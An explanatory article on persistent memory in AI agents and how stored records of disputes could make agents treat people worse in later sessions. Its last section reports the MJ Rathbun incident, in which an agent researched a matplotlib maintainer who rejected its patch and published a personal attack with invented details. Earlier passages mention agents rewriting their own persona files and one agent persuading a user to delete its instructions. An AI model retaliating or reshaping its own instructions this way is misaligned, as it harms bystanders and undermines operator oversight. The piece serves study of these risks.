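# Persistent memory in AI agents and the carrying of conflict from one session to the next

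## What does an agent keep between sessions, and when does that amount to a carried conflict?

Persistent memory in an AI agent is information that software stores outside the language model and supplies to it again later. Developers add it so that an agent can continue a long project or so that its user does not have to repeat explanations. The stored information can also include a record of a conflict. An agent may keep a note about a customer who insulted it, a programmer who rejected its work or another agent that broke a deal, then find the note a week later and treat that party worse because of it. The evidence on whether agents do this is hard to interpret without knowing what they keep between sessions and what they lose.

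### Models, context windows and sessions

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Training sets its internal numbers, and ordinary use does not change them. The model's only information about the present situation is in its context window, the text it can read at one time. This can include instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the surrounding software has added. A session is one continuous run, and the software clears the window when the session ends.

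A bare model is stateless, meaning that it starts each session with nothing from earlier ones. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory designs, treats this as the defect that memory is meant to fix. Suppose someone spends Monday evening insulting a model and comes back on Tuesday. The model answers them as it would answer anyone who typed the same words, because its input contains no trace of Monday, and not because it has forgiven them.

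An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, and able to take several steps towards a goal. The tools raise the stakes. A chatbot can at worst be rude to the person in front of it, whereas an agent with an email account can write to that person's employer. Luo and colleagues express one step of an agent's work as

*aₜ* ~ *π*_θ(*aₜ* | *I*, *oₜ*, *mₜ*)

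Here *aₜ* is the action the agent takes at step *t*, *I* is its fixed instructions, and *oₜ* is what it has just observed, such as a new message. *mₜ* is the set of records the software has retrieved from the memory store *M* because they seem relevant to *oₜ*. The model's trained numbers, θ, stay the same throughout. The sign ~ means that the action is drawn at random, using the probabilities the model assigns to the options. So if an agent with unchanged instructions gives the same message a friendly answer in March and a hostile one in April, the difference came from what the software retrieved or from chance.

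### Memory as text added to the prompt

In the simplest design, the software does not even select. It keeps a list of short statements and pastes the whole list in front of whatever the user types next. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark on which stored memories often spoiled the answers of chat assistants, set the design out formally. The store is a set of statements, *M* = {*m₁*, …, *mₙ*}. The user sends a request, *q*. The software then builds the prompt

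*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*]

where ‖ means joining one text to another, and the model draws its response from the continuations it finds likely given *p*. In the benchmark's test cases *M* held between 4 and 16 statements, ten on average. The past reaches the model as a few more lines to read. "The user is vegetarian" works in this way, and so would "this user lied to me about the deadline".

By late 2026, this kind of memory is common. Vonk's September comparison, *Which AI assistant?* (2026), found it in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity. Gemini users need a personal account with the activity setting on, while Claude has memory on by default on every personal plan, including the free one. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In April 2024, the model began saving a list of facts during chats, usually on a strong cue such as "remember". In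 April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes memories from them. The June version went first to paying users in the United States, with free users due to follow within weeks.

Memory also helps agents. Rijo (2026), in the trade-press explainer *Agent memory*, reports that it raised Anthropic's results on an internal test of agents by 39%. Operators, the people or organisations that set agents up and can change or stop them, therefore have a good reason to leave memory on.

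Memories can also move between companies. In March 2026 Google released a tool that imports into Gemini what another assistant has stored about a person. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay prompted by that tool, objects to the marketing of memory as "being known". It describes memory as a log that records "what a system decided you meant" more than what someone said. This concern applies especially to quarrels, because the parties seldom agree on what anyone meant.

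### OpenClaw's files and wake-ups

OpenClaw is an open-source program that people run on their own machines. It links a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, tools and a scheduler, and it keeps its memory in plain text files that anyone can open and read. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives the layout, of which these are the parts that matter for memory:

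| File | Contents | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | The persona: character, tone, boundaries | Every session |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Curated long-term facts, decisions and short summaries | Start of the main private session, not in group chats |
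| memory/ (one file per day) | Daily notes: observations, session summaries, raw detail | Today's and yesterday's after a manual reset; older ones through search |

The search tool matches by both meaning and keyword, so a query can find a note about "the maintainer who closed my request" even when the query uses quite different words. A background process scores the daily notes and promotes some of them to MEMORY.md, the permanent file.

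SOUL.md is the persona file, which sets out who the agent is and how it should behave. A new agent starts from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which contains the sentence "Each session, you wake up fresh." The template allows the agent to revise the file as long as it tells the user. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. The agents could edit every file in their workspace, including their operating instructions. An account of a quarrel could therefore end up in a diary, in long-term memory, or in an agent's description of its own character.

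OpenClaw also encourages agents to write a lot down. The July 2026 version of its *AGENTS.md* asked them to record "significant events, thoughts, decisions, opinions, lessons learned". This covers quarrels, though the instruction isn't about them, because a quarrel is a significant event and tends to leave an agent with an opinion.

Suppose an agent falls out with somebody in a group channel, and an entry about it ends up in MEMORY.md. Because a rule keeps that file out of group chats, the entry will not be in the model's context when that person next writes in the channel, although the channel's own history may be. The entry will be there when the agent talks privately with its owner, and when the agent acts on a schedule with nobody talking to it.

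Such scheduled wake-ups let an agent act without a person prompting it. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had two kinds. By default, a "heartbeat" prompted the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist file and deal with anything that needed attention. "Cron jobs" ran tasks at set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the developers have since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, and first-time setup creates one called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation. The scheduler can send the output to a chat channel, as described in OpenClaw's *Automations*. On the default schedule, an agent with a dispute in its long-term memory has up to 48 opportunities a day to act on it.

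Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents very rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue their own goals. Instead, the agents asked their owners for detailed instructions. Even one agent ordered to act autonomously did this. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, both from early 2026, and later models may well show more initiative.

### Four conditions for a carried conflict

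A conflict record is a stored record of a dispute, refusal, insult or betrayal, tied to an identifiable party. An agent may hold many of these and do nothing with them. A carried conflict is worse conduct towards a party in a later session, caused by such a record, and it requires four things:

1. The agent's memory holds a conflict record about a person or another agent whom it can identify again.
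2. The record is in the context window in a later session than the one in which the dispute took place.
3. The agent behaves differently towards that party than the same agent would without the record.
4. The difference is for the worse. The party gets less honesty, fairness, help or safety, and the shortfall goes beyond what protection against a repeat of the wrong would require.

OpenAI's announcement gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a stored instruction. It comes close to the definition of a carried conflict because it names a person, hints at a falling-out and changes what ChatGPT does from then on, but it leaves Stan no worse off.

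This definition depends mainly on comparing the agent with the same agent lacking the record. Human quarrels never allow this comparison, because nobody can remove last year's insult from a colleague's memory and hold the meeting again. An agent's operator can remove the conflict record *c* from the store and send the same request again, so that one prompt is [*M* ‖ *q*] and the other is [*M* ∖ {*c*} ‖ *q*]. Because each response is a random draw, the operator has to run both prompts many times and compare how often the bad conduct appears. The operator also has to remove every version of *c*, which may be in the daily notes, MEMORY.md and perhaps the persona file. Incidents outside the laboratory almost never come with such a comparison. With only one run, and the record present, it is uncertain whether the agent would have treated a stranger any better.

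"Grudge" here refers only to conduct that meets the four conditions. Shapira and colleagues similarly use words like "believed" and "refused" for observable behaviour and self-reports, without making claims about inner experience. An agent could meet every condition without feeling anything. An agent that filled its diary with resentment but went on treating its critic impeccably would not be carrying a conflict.

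An agent that looks after a forum's inbox might keep a list of accounts that have sent threats. It recognises those accounts, sees the list every day, and ignores messages from them that it would otherwise answer. This is plainly worse for the blocked person, but the block only prevents further threats, so it is not a carried conflict. It would become one if the agent went further, for instance by rejecting a sound bug report that the same person had filed elsewhere, or by warning strangers to avoid them. The boundary is not sharp, because people disagree about how much caution a past wrong justifies. A researcher who counts every loss of cooperation as harm will find more carried conflicts than one who makes allowance for self-protection.

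Anger within one long session falls outside the definition. If a user and an agent trade insults for three hours and the agent's replies get steadily nastier, the insults are still in the context window, so the agent doesn't need a stored record to retrieve them. This case is awkward because a setting determines when a session ends. In July 2026, OpenClaw started a new session every day at four in the morning by default. By late November, according to OpenClaw's *Session management*, the default was no automatic reset. A conversation now runs until the user resets it, and as it grows the software condenses the older part into a summary, a step known as compaction. Under the July default, hostility the next morning would have pointed to a stored record. Under the current default, an agent can still be hostile in the third week of a single session because of a summary that works much like a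 note. Strictly, that is still anger within a session. Anyone investigating such a case needs to establish when the session began, which OpenClaw logs, as well as how many days passed.

A mention of a feud is also weak evidence that an agent carried a conflict between sessions. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page by Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group whose agents took part in the February study, includes a cheerful mention of an agent that after a week has "a running feud with its sibling agent about who coordinates better". The other party is identifiable, and "running" suggests that the dispute outlasted a session. But the lab quotes no record, makes no comparison and does not report that either agent treated the other badly, so the feud may have been banter.

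If an operator instructs an agent to criticise a certain person at every opportunity, the agent will attack that person in session after session. Deleting its notes about the person won't stop the attacks, because the instruction causes them. The agent is pursuing the operator's quarrel. The cause is less clear when the operator supplies only a combative persona and the agent finds its own target. The same uncertainty applies to MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The test is again to run the agent without the notes, this time keeping the persona. If the hostility towards that one person disappears, the notes were a cause of it, along with the persona.

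## How is a quarrel written down, stored and brought back?

People mostly design memory systems for purposes other than recording quarrels, such as remembering a user's time zone. But their design choices largely determine whether a quarrel is gone within a week or appears in the model's context every day for a year.

In an invented example, an agent offers a patch to an open-source library that parses dates on Monday 2 March. Ines Duarte, who maintains the library under the handle "iduarte", rejects it. She writes that the patch has no tests for time zones and asks the agent to stop wasting reviewers' time. On Wednesday 11 March, she thanks the same agent for a clear bug report. The next day, the agent's owner asks it to fix something else in her library.

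### Writing the note

The software can save Duarte's comment word for word. The agent can also write a note about it, and notes about the same comment could differ a good deal:

- "iduarte closed my date patch on 2 March. Reason given: no time-zone tests."
- "iduarte was rude about my date patch."
- "iduarte dislikes AI contributors and blocks their work."

The note about tests would help the agent write a better patch. The note about AI contributors is a guess, since Duarte never mentioned AI, and it turns a complaint about one patch into a general attitude. A model that reads that note in June cannot tell from the text that it began as a guess.

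Developers differ on which kind of note they want. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code, prompts and settings of twelve open-source projects for personal agents. Four were companions, meant as a friend, partner or character, four were assistants, and one was both. The other three were components that add memory or timers to another system. The researchers did not run the software, so they can describe what developers configured but not how the agents behave. They also chose the twelve for contrast from 93 eligible projects, so counts across the sample are weak evidence about agents in general.

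Some of these systems store what the user said, and others also store what the model concluded. GAIA, an assistant, has instructions to treat the user's statements as evidence and to leave out the assistant's claims, so that it does not later treat guesses as facts about the user. The companion app Miru stores impressions the model forms from the dialogue. Psycheros, another companion, uses a model to pick out moments by their emotional tone and significance for the relationship. An agent configured like GAIA would probably write the note about tests, while one configured like Miru might well write either of the others.

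The split only roughly follows the line between assistants and companions. N.E.K.O is a companion, but it preserves the user's corrections in its summaries. GAIA's rule is only an instruction in a prompt, which a model can fail to follow. All of these rules concern the agent's own user. Duarte is an outsider, so it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the same habits would shape a note about her.

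The agent may write the note when nobody is talking about Duarte. Before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it runs a turn, hidden from the chat, that reminds the agent to save anything important to its memory files. According to Feng and colleagues, the prompt for this step directs additions to the dated daily notes and protects the core identity files. A quarrel saved this way should therefore end up in the daily notes, not in the agent's description of its own character.

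### Tying it to a person

In a plain text file, only the string "iduarte" connects the note to Duarte. If she writes from a work email address under her full name, the agent may not link her to the note. If she uses the same handle everywhere, a keyword search will reliably find it. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, tested eight memory and retrieval systems on questions about scientific papers. On a set of 252 papers full of distinctive names for models and software, adding keyword search to search by meaning improved results more than any other change. A handle is similarly distinctive, so the search methods that help a research agent should also be good at finding notes about past opponents.

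A match on the name can also bring back the wrong episode. Yang, Kan and colleagues (2026) call this "context collapse" in *RaMem*. Once software has compressed experiences into short fragments, records from different situations look equally relevant because they mention the same person. Suppose Duarte changes her rules in May to accept patches without time-zone tests. A search in June for her testing policy could still put the March refusal at the top, with nothing to show that it predates the change.

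RaMem stores each record with the event's time, place, participants and topic, and the session in which it came up. When a query arrives, the software infers which of these details the answer should match and ranks the matching records first. It keeps the others as a fallback, because a wrong inference could exclude the right memory. With GPT-4o, an older model, RaMem's average F1 score on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, was 51.7, compared with 39.1 for the best earlier system. LoCoMo measures whether a system answers questions correctly, not whether an agent treats people fairly, but an agent that confuses one dispute with another is unlikely to treat Duarte fairly.

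### Four designs for keeping it

The main designs differ in how much of the refusal they preserve and in what puts it in front of the model again.

| Design | What remains of Duarte's refusal | What brings it back | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every word, hers and the agent's | Continuing the conversation, or searching old ones | Cost, and the model's attention to long texts |
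| Notes loaded every session | A line or two in the agent's words | The start of any session, on any subject | The space reserved for notes |
| Searched store | One record among thousands | A query that resembles it | The ranking of results |
| Persona or relationship file | An attitude, a trait or a rule | Every turn, or every session | Who has permission to edit the file |

A transcript is the fairest to Duarte, because it includes the reason she gave and whatever the agent wrote to provoke her. Luo and colleagues class it as linear storage, a chronological stream of text from which the oldest part usually drops out first. Developers seldom give the model a whole history because, as Sheverev and colleagues explain, models tend to lose information in the middle of a long context, and rereading everything on each turn costs money and takes time.

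OpenClaw does keep the transcripts. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the program, found them in a sessions folder, separate from the daily notes, the persona and memory files, and the search index. But in May 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory search* left transcripts out of searches unless the operator chose to include them. With that default, the model would work from the agent's shorter account of the refusal and would not read the transcript, which is the fullest account.

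An account of a quarrel may also survive after it is replaced or deleted. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA and the companion pulse keep superseded facts alongside the current ones. The assistant Leon marks a record as deleted but permanently removes it only after a retention period.

An agent doesn't have to search for notes that load every session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model keeps notes based on the user's corrections and preferences, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes load at the start of every conversation. If those include a line about Duarte, the model reads it before starting work, even on something that has nothing to do with her. Lines past the limit don't load. Anthropic describes these notes as context, not enforced configuration, so the model could ignore a line reading "be civil to iduarte" just as it could ignore a complaint about her.

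The space for such notes can be very small. In Reflexion, a 2023 method covered in Sheverev and colleagues' survey, the agent writes a short post-mortem after each attempt at a task and reads it before the next. The buffer was capped at one to three entries because a longer one gave the agent contradictory advice. New entries would soon push out the note about the refusal.

A persona file, by contrast, can preserve the effect of a quarrel after the text no longer mentions it. Shapira and colleagues describe how OpenClaw inserted SOUL.md into the model's context on every turn. If the agent added the sentence "I don't back down when gatekeepers dismiss my work" after Duarte's comment, the sentence wouldn't be a conflict record, because it names nobody. It would still affect how the agent deals with Duarte and every other maintainer. An operator who searched the files for her name and deleted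 every hit would leave it in place.

Some researchers therefore stop agents from editing the file. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), none of the thirteen OpenClaw agents had permission to write to its own SOUL.md, because an agent's personality had drifted in an earlier case. But an agent without this permission could still persuade a person to change its instructions. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One had deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions she had written for the agent, at what she called the agent's "strong suggestion".

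Relationship files are a milder form of the same design. Pulse keeps separate records of the agent, the user and the relationship between them. It prompts the model to revise any record left unchanged for 30 days, and after 90 days the prompt puts more emphasis on growth. A scheduled revision could soften an old grievance or embellish it, and the code alone doesn't show which. OpenClaw's USER.md also covers relationships. Its entries are directives, each dated and labelled as active or superseded. An entry such as "Don't send patches to iduarte" would fit this format well and would stay in force until somebody marked it superseded.

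*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) compares the influence of persona and accumulated memory on agents in a simulated society. The researchers transplanted one agent's memory into another that kept its own persona, and also transplanted personas into agents that kept their own memory. Across twenty pairs, either transplant moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and memory moved it slightly further than persona did. So an agent's notes can change its behaviour a good deal even if its persona file stays the same. The two influences are hard to separate completely, because an agent's persona shapes the memories it writes. The researchers measured general behaviour, not how an agent treated any one party.

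### Ranking the records: the Generative Agents score

A searched store can hold years of records, but only a few fit in the context window, so the software has to rank them. The best-known method comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who filled a simulated village called Smallville with characters run by a language model. Each character had a "memory stream", a list of everything it had perceived, and the software scored every item in it:

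score = *α*₁ × recency + *α*₂ × importance + *α*₃ × relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the record, so it halves in a little under six days. For importance, the software asks the model to rate each new memory from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1, and a break-up and a college acceptance as examples of a 10. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. An embedding model turns both texts into lists of numbers, which the software compares. The software then rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with every weight *α* set to 1.

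The following example applies this to Duarte on Thursday 12 March. To keep the arithmetic simple, it divides the importance ratings by ten and skips the rescaling. It assumes that the model rated her insult 9 and her thanks 2, and that both are equally relevant to a new patch for her library.

| Record | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
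| The insult | 240 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| The thanks | 24 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.89 |

The ten-day-old insult outranks yesterday's thanks and ties with a thank-you from this very minute, at 2.00. Because the terms are added, age can remove at most one point from a score. An insult whose recency has dropped to zero still scores 1.70. A thank-you scores 1.00 plus its recency, which falls below 0.70 after about 71 hours. On these numbers, an insult from years ago outranks any thank-you more than three days old.

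The software also measures recency from the last retrieval, so each time it retrieves the insult, the insult's recency returns to 1 and its score to 2.70. If the agent deals with Duarte once a week and the record comes up each time, its recency never drops below 0.43, nor its score below 2.13. The score of an insult from a maintainer whom the agent never meets again falls to 1.70. The insults that keep higher scores therefore come from people the agent meets regularly, whom it also has the most chances to treat badly.

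The example exaggerates the contrast in one respect, because the software includes as many top-ranked records as will fit. The insult and the thanks may both reach the model, and if they do, retrieval refreshes both. Ranking matters most when space is tight, which depends on the system. Sheverev and colleagues saw one system, Graphiti, return up to 2.6 million characters for a single question.

The software sets the importance rating when it creates the record. If Duarte later apologises, the apology becomes a new record with its own rating, and the insult keeps its 9. High ratings also help to trigger what Park and colleagues call reflection. Whenever the ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the model generated three general questions from the agent's latest 100 records and wrote "insights" with references to the evidence. These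 insights went into the memory stream as new records. Several cool exchanges with Duarte could produce the record "Duarte does not respect my work", with its own rating and a new date, and later reflections could build on it.

### What current designs do instead

According to Sheverev and colleagues, most retrieval-based memory systems still use some version of this score, and nearly all later systems have refined or replaced one of its parts. Several newer systems in their survey would treat Duarte quite differently.

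- Graphiti stores the date on which each fact became true and the date on which it stopped being true. "Duarte requires time-zone tests" would remain correct for March without describing June.
- A-MEM links each new note to similar old ones and rewrites the descriptions of the old notes in the light of the new. A second clash with Duarte could darken the record of the first, and her thanks could lighten it.
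- Hindsight separates opinions from facts about the world, experiences and observations, which would at least file "dislikes AI contributors" under opinions.
- Nemori admits an episode only if it is surprising given what the store already contains. Duarte's first refusal would probably get in, while her fifth might not.

In the May 2026 version of OpenClaw, operators could switch on a decay that halves a note's weight every 30 days. Because the decay is a multiplier, an old insult eventually loses almost all its weight. A daily note keeps 79% after ten days and about 0.02% after a year. Nothing decays in MEMORY.md, the permanent file, so what matters most in OpenClaw is whether a note about Duarte gets promoted to that file.

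A job called "dreaming", on by default, makes that selection at three every morning. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* page lists the weights the job uses to score candidates: 0.30 for relevance, 0.24 for how many signals the record has accumulated, 0.15 for how many different queries have found it, 0.15 for recency, 0.10 for recurrence over several days, and 0.06 for richness of concepts. None of the six measures emotion. Nearly half the weight goes to how often and how variously a record comes up, and a record must also be recalled a minimum number of times to qualify. Under this scheme, mild friction with someone who turns up in every project could become permanent, while a savage insult from someone who never reappears would stay in the daily notes.

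Two safeguards reduce the risk that recalling a quarrel reinforces it. When the job reads old transcripts, it removes text that the software had retrieved from memory, so recalling a grievance does not create a new copy of it. The job also ignores transcripts of scheduled runs, so if an agent reviewed the Duarte affair every half hour on a timer, those transcripts would not add to the evidence.

Another safeguard could work against Duarte. The job accepts candidate memories from the owner or the agent and discards those from untrusted sources, presumably to stop strangers from planting memories. Duarte's comment reached the agent as web content, which counts as untrusted. The agent wrote its own note about the comment, and the documentation's wording suggests that the software classes such a note as coming from the agent. If so, the filter would discard Duarte's comment but accept the agent's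 account of it.

### Four fates of a refusal

Feng and colleagues studied what happens after a user turns down something the agent offers. They found four different outcomes, and each suggests what an agent might do with Duarte's rejection of its patch.

When a user declines a mini-game in N.E.K.O, the program enforces a longer pause before the next invitation. An agent built the same way would leave Duarte's library alone for a while and then try again.

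Leon uses a model to judge whether the user's reply is a refusal. If the model classifies it as one, Leon makes similar suggestions less often and spaces them further apart. This lasts longer than a pause, but it depends on the model's reading of the reply, and "maybe later" could be read as a refusal or as a request to wait. Duarte's comment would be hard to classify, since she objected to missing tests and might have welcomed the patch with tests included.

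GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined. No code enforces this, so the model could repeat an offer if it fails to follow the instruction.

Miru stores the user's responses to earlier approaches in the records that describe the relationship. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows the user these entries. N.E.K.O, Leon and GAIA all adjust what the agent offers next, while Miru adds to an account of the agent's relationship with a particular person, which the model can draw on in situations unrelated to the original offer. Of the four, Miru comes closest to keeping a conflict record, though the record need not be hostile and the researchers did not see any actual entries.

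Miru's developers also prompt the model to treat silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. While the app is running, the variables for the agent's mood and its estimate of the user's mood change as the absence grows. Other projects give the gap no emotional meaning. Pulse, for instance, gives the model the elapsed time so that it doesn't answer a days-old message as though the conversation had only paused.

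Maintainers of open-source projects often leave requests unanswered for weeks. An agent primed to read that silence as coldness could record a slight that never happened. Miru's own prompts are friendlier and encourage a light greeting that does not demand a reply.

Ombre Brain, a memory component for companions, goes furthest in keeping intense moments. It scores each memory for importance and emotion, and lets memories fade over time, on the model of human forgetting, unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. A bad quarrel could meet all three conditions, while Duarte's thank-you for a bug report would probably meet none. Ombre Brain archives faded memories rather than erasing them. Feng and colleagues point out that a detail the user wanted to keep may disappear, while a moment they would rather forget persists because it was intense.

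### An occasion to act

Some records never get back to the model. The companion add-on dylan-heartbeat has the model write diary entries, including some about times it decided not to message the user, but Feng and colleagues found no code that feeds the diary back into later prompts. Without such code, even bitter entries could not carry a conflict into a later session.

A record that reaches the model may still have little effect. Sheverev and colleagues cite work in which systems with near-perfect scores for recalling facts dropped to between 40% and 60% when they had to use the same facts in a task. An agent could have the note about Duarte in its context window and still write her an ordinary patch.

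Something must also prompt the agent to act. On 12 March its owner does so by asking for another fix, and at other times a timer might. In the code that Feng and colleagues read, OpenClaw's recurring job runs only if the session is idle and the checklist is not empty. It also asks the model for a "no reply" marker when there is nothing useful to do. The default schedule therefore gives an agent at most 48 opportunities a day, and many agents will have far fewer.

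Either the program or the model may decide whether a message is sent after the timer goes off. In the assistant Sentient, the program holds back notifications during quiet hours, whatever the model proposes. In dylan-heartbeat, the model must produce an explicit marker to stay silent, and anything else it writes goes straight to the user's phone. A passing remark about an old dispute would therefore reach the user at once, even overnight, when Sentient would hold it back.

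One of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed described a benign version of the whole sequence. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, a scheduled wake-up started her companion, and it searched the school's website without being asked. She was moved that it had remembered. "Waking him up was programmed," she told the researchers, but she saw what it did next as its own decision. In her account, which nobody checked against the system's logs, an old remark, a timer and a free choice of activity together led to the search. If the remark had been about Duarte, the same steps could have led the agent back to her.

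## What do the recorded incidents show?

A real incident resembles the invented quarrel with Ines Duarte. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a patch to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the patch. Half an hour later, the agent posted a link to an article it had just published attacking him by name. The agent retaliated, and of the public incidents this one seems the most likely to show an agent carrying a conflict from one session to the next. However, most of the evidence that would tie the retaliation to memory is missing.

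### The refusal, the attack and the apology

The patch swapped one method of stacking arrays of numbers for another. By the agent's measurements, this cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts about the affair, Shambaugh calls the refusal routine. Volunteers were struggling with a surge of poor code from AI tools, and matplotlib required every contribution to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself and spent longer describing it than the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from making it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have merged anyone's version.

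The agent had read part of this explanation. In its attack, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Gatekeeping in Open Source* (2026), it quoted Shambaugh's comment that the task was "better used for human contributors to learn how to contribute" and treated the comment as a pretext.

To build its case, the agent looked into Shambaugh's past. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post from the same night, lists the commands it ran on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work. Under the label "Research the target", it fetched Shambaugh's profile and contributions. It found at least seven performance patches of his that the project had accepted. One gave a 25% speed-up, less than the 36% from the agent's own patch, and the agent accused him of hypocrisy. According to Shambaugh, it also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The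 finished article, about 1,100 words long, attributed the refusal to his psychology, claiming that he felt threatened by a machine that could do his work and was protecting his "little fiefdom".

The agent then returned to the closed request and left a comment, linking to the article and telling Shambaugh that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. DeepakNess, a blogger who followed the thread, says this happened about 30 minutes after the refusal.

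*Two Hours of War* reads like a work report. The agent listed a command that would not run and an incorrect link under "Obstacles", and gave its attack on Shambaugh a separate heading, "Counterattack". The lessons it drew included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responds or "doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents in support of rights for AI contributors.

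The agent then apologised but left its attack online. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) holds a copy of the apology, in which the agent admitted that it had "crossed a line" and been personal and unfair. It accepted that maintainers have good reasons for setting boundaries, and promised to read a project's policies before contributing and to write about the work instead of the people.

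The refusal, the attack and the apology are all dated 10 or 11 February 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the incident to the 11th, but includes a report from The Register that puts the refusal on Tuesday the 10th. The agent's posts, including the apology, are dated the 11th. Shambaugh found from the account's GitHub activity that the agent was active continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. The refusal and the attack therefore both fell in the night of 10 to 11 February, and time zones probably explain why one source says Tuesday and another Wednesday. The apology had appeared by 12 February, when Willison's *12th February 2026* (2026) linked to Shambaugh's first post, which mentions it.

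### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces much of the operator's statement in his fourth post. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The agent therefore relied largely on its files for continuity from one day to the next.

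The operator had also asked the agent to blog often about its work, reflect on possible improvements and document its dealings on GitHub, which saved the operator from having to read its messages. This request covered an article about a rejected patch, but not one about the psychology of the person who rejected it.

By this account, the operator's only supervision was replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond by itself and not to ask. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The apology may have been prompted by that instruction,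 by the long reply Shambaugh had written in the thread, or both, and nobody has published the logs that would settle the question.

Even on this version of events, the operator had removed the only step where a person might have stopped the article. They also kept the agent running for days after the article appeared and did not explain why.

### Did anyone tell the agent to attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack or foresaw and approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

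The 5% is low for good reasons. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for two and a half days. It researched and published two articles of about a thousand words each, back to back, faster than a person could have done by hand. The prose has the usual marks of machine writing, while the operator's statement wanders and has spelling mistakes. The operator's statement also has the curly apostrophes a word processor makes, while the agent's writing has straight ones. But no agent was known to have done anything like this before. Shambaugh also cites a Tsinghua University study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, which estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity.

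Most of this evidence, however, does little to show whether the operator gave the order. An operator can send a running agent one line, such as "write something about this guy", and what follows will look the same from outside as if the agent had acted unprompted, with equally regular activity, equally fast research and the same straight apostrophes. Choosing between 75% and 20% therefore requires other evidence.

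As evidence that the agent acted autonomously, Shambaugh points out that nobody had much reason to expect the article to spread. A troll would probably not have apologised and then left everyone else alone. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was cleaning up after the agent. The operator eventually came forward, and the agent had written in a GitHub comment that it received corrective guidance only after the incident. That comment is weak evidence because the agent also seemed to say in it that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on it much.

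Several facts support the view that the operator directed the agent. The operator is anonymous, unverifiable and has an obvious interest in seeming uninvolved. The statement and the persona file published with it could be inventions. The operator could send messages throughout the 59 hours, and the excitement around OpenClaw gave people a reason to pretend that their agents were acting alone. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story starting to spread widely, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely responsible.

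Many readers were less inclined to believe the operator. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter argued that the statement undermined the story because it proved that a human had been able to post to the agent's blog all along. Another thought the agent sounded too much like the operator and suspected that it had only rephrased what it was given. Évelyne, a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, thought the attack didn't fit the agent's earlier posts and suggested that someone had been role-playing through it. On this theory, the operator enjoyed being the character and took it personally when the project rejected the character for what it was. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a post by the security writer Schneier, objected that nothing showed that the AI was working without supervision. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes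 About AI Generated Article* referred to an "alleged AI agent" and complained that people were overhyping such agents.

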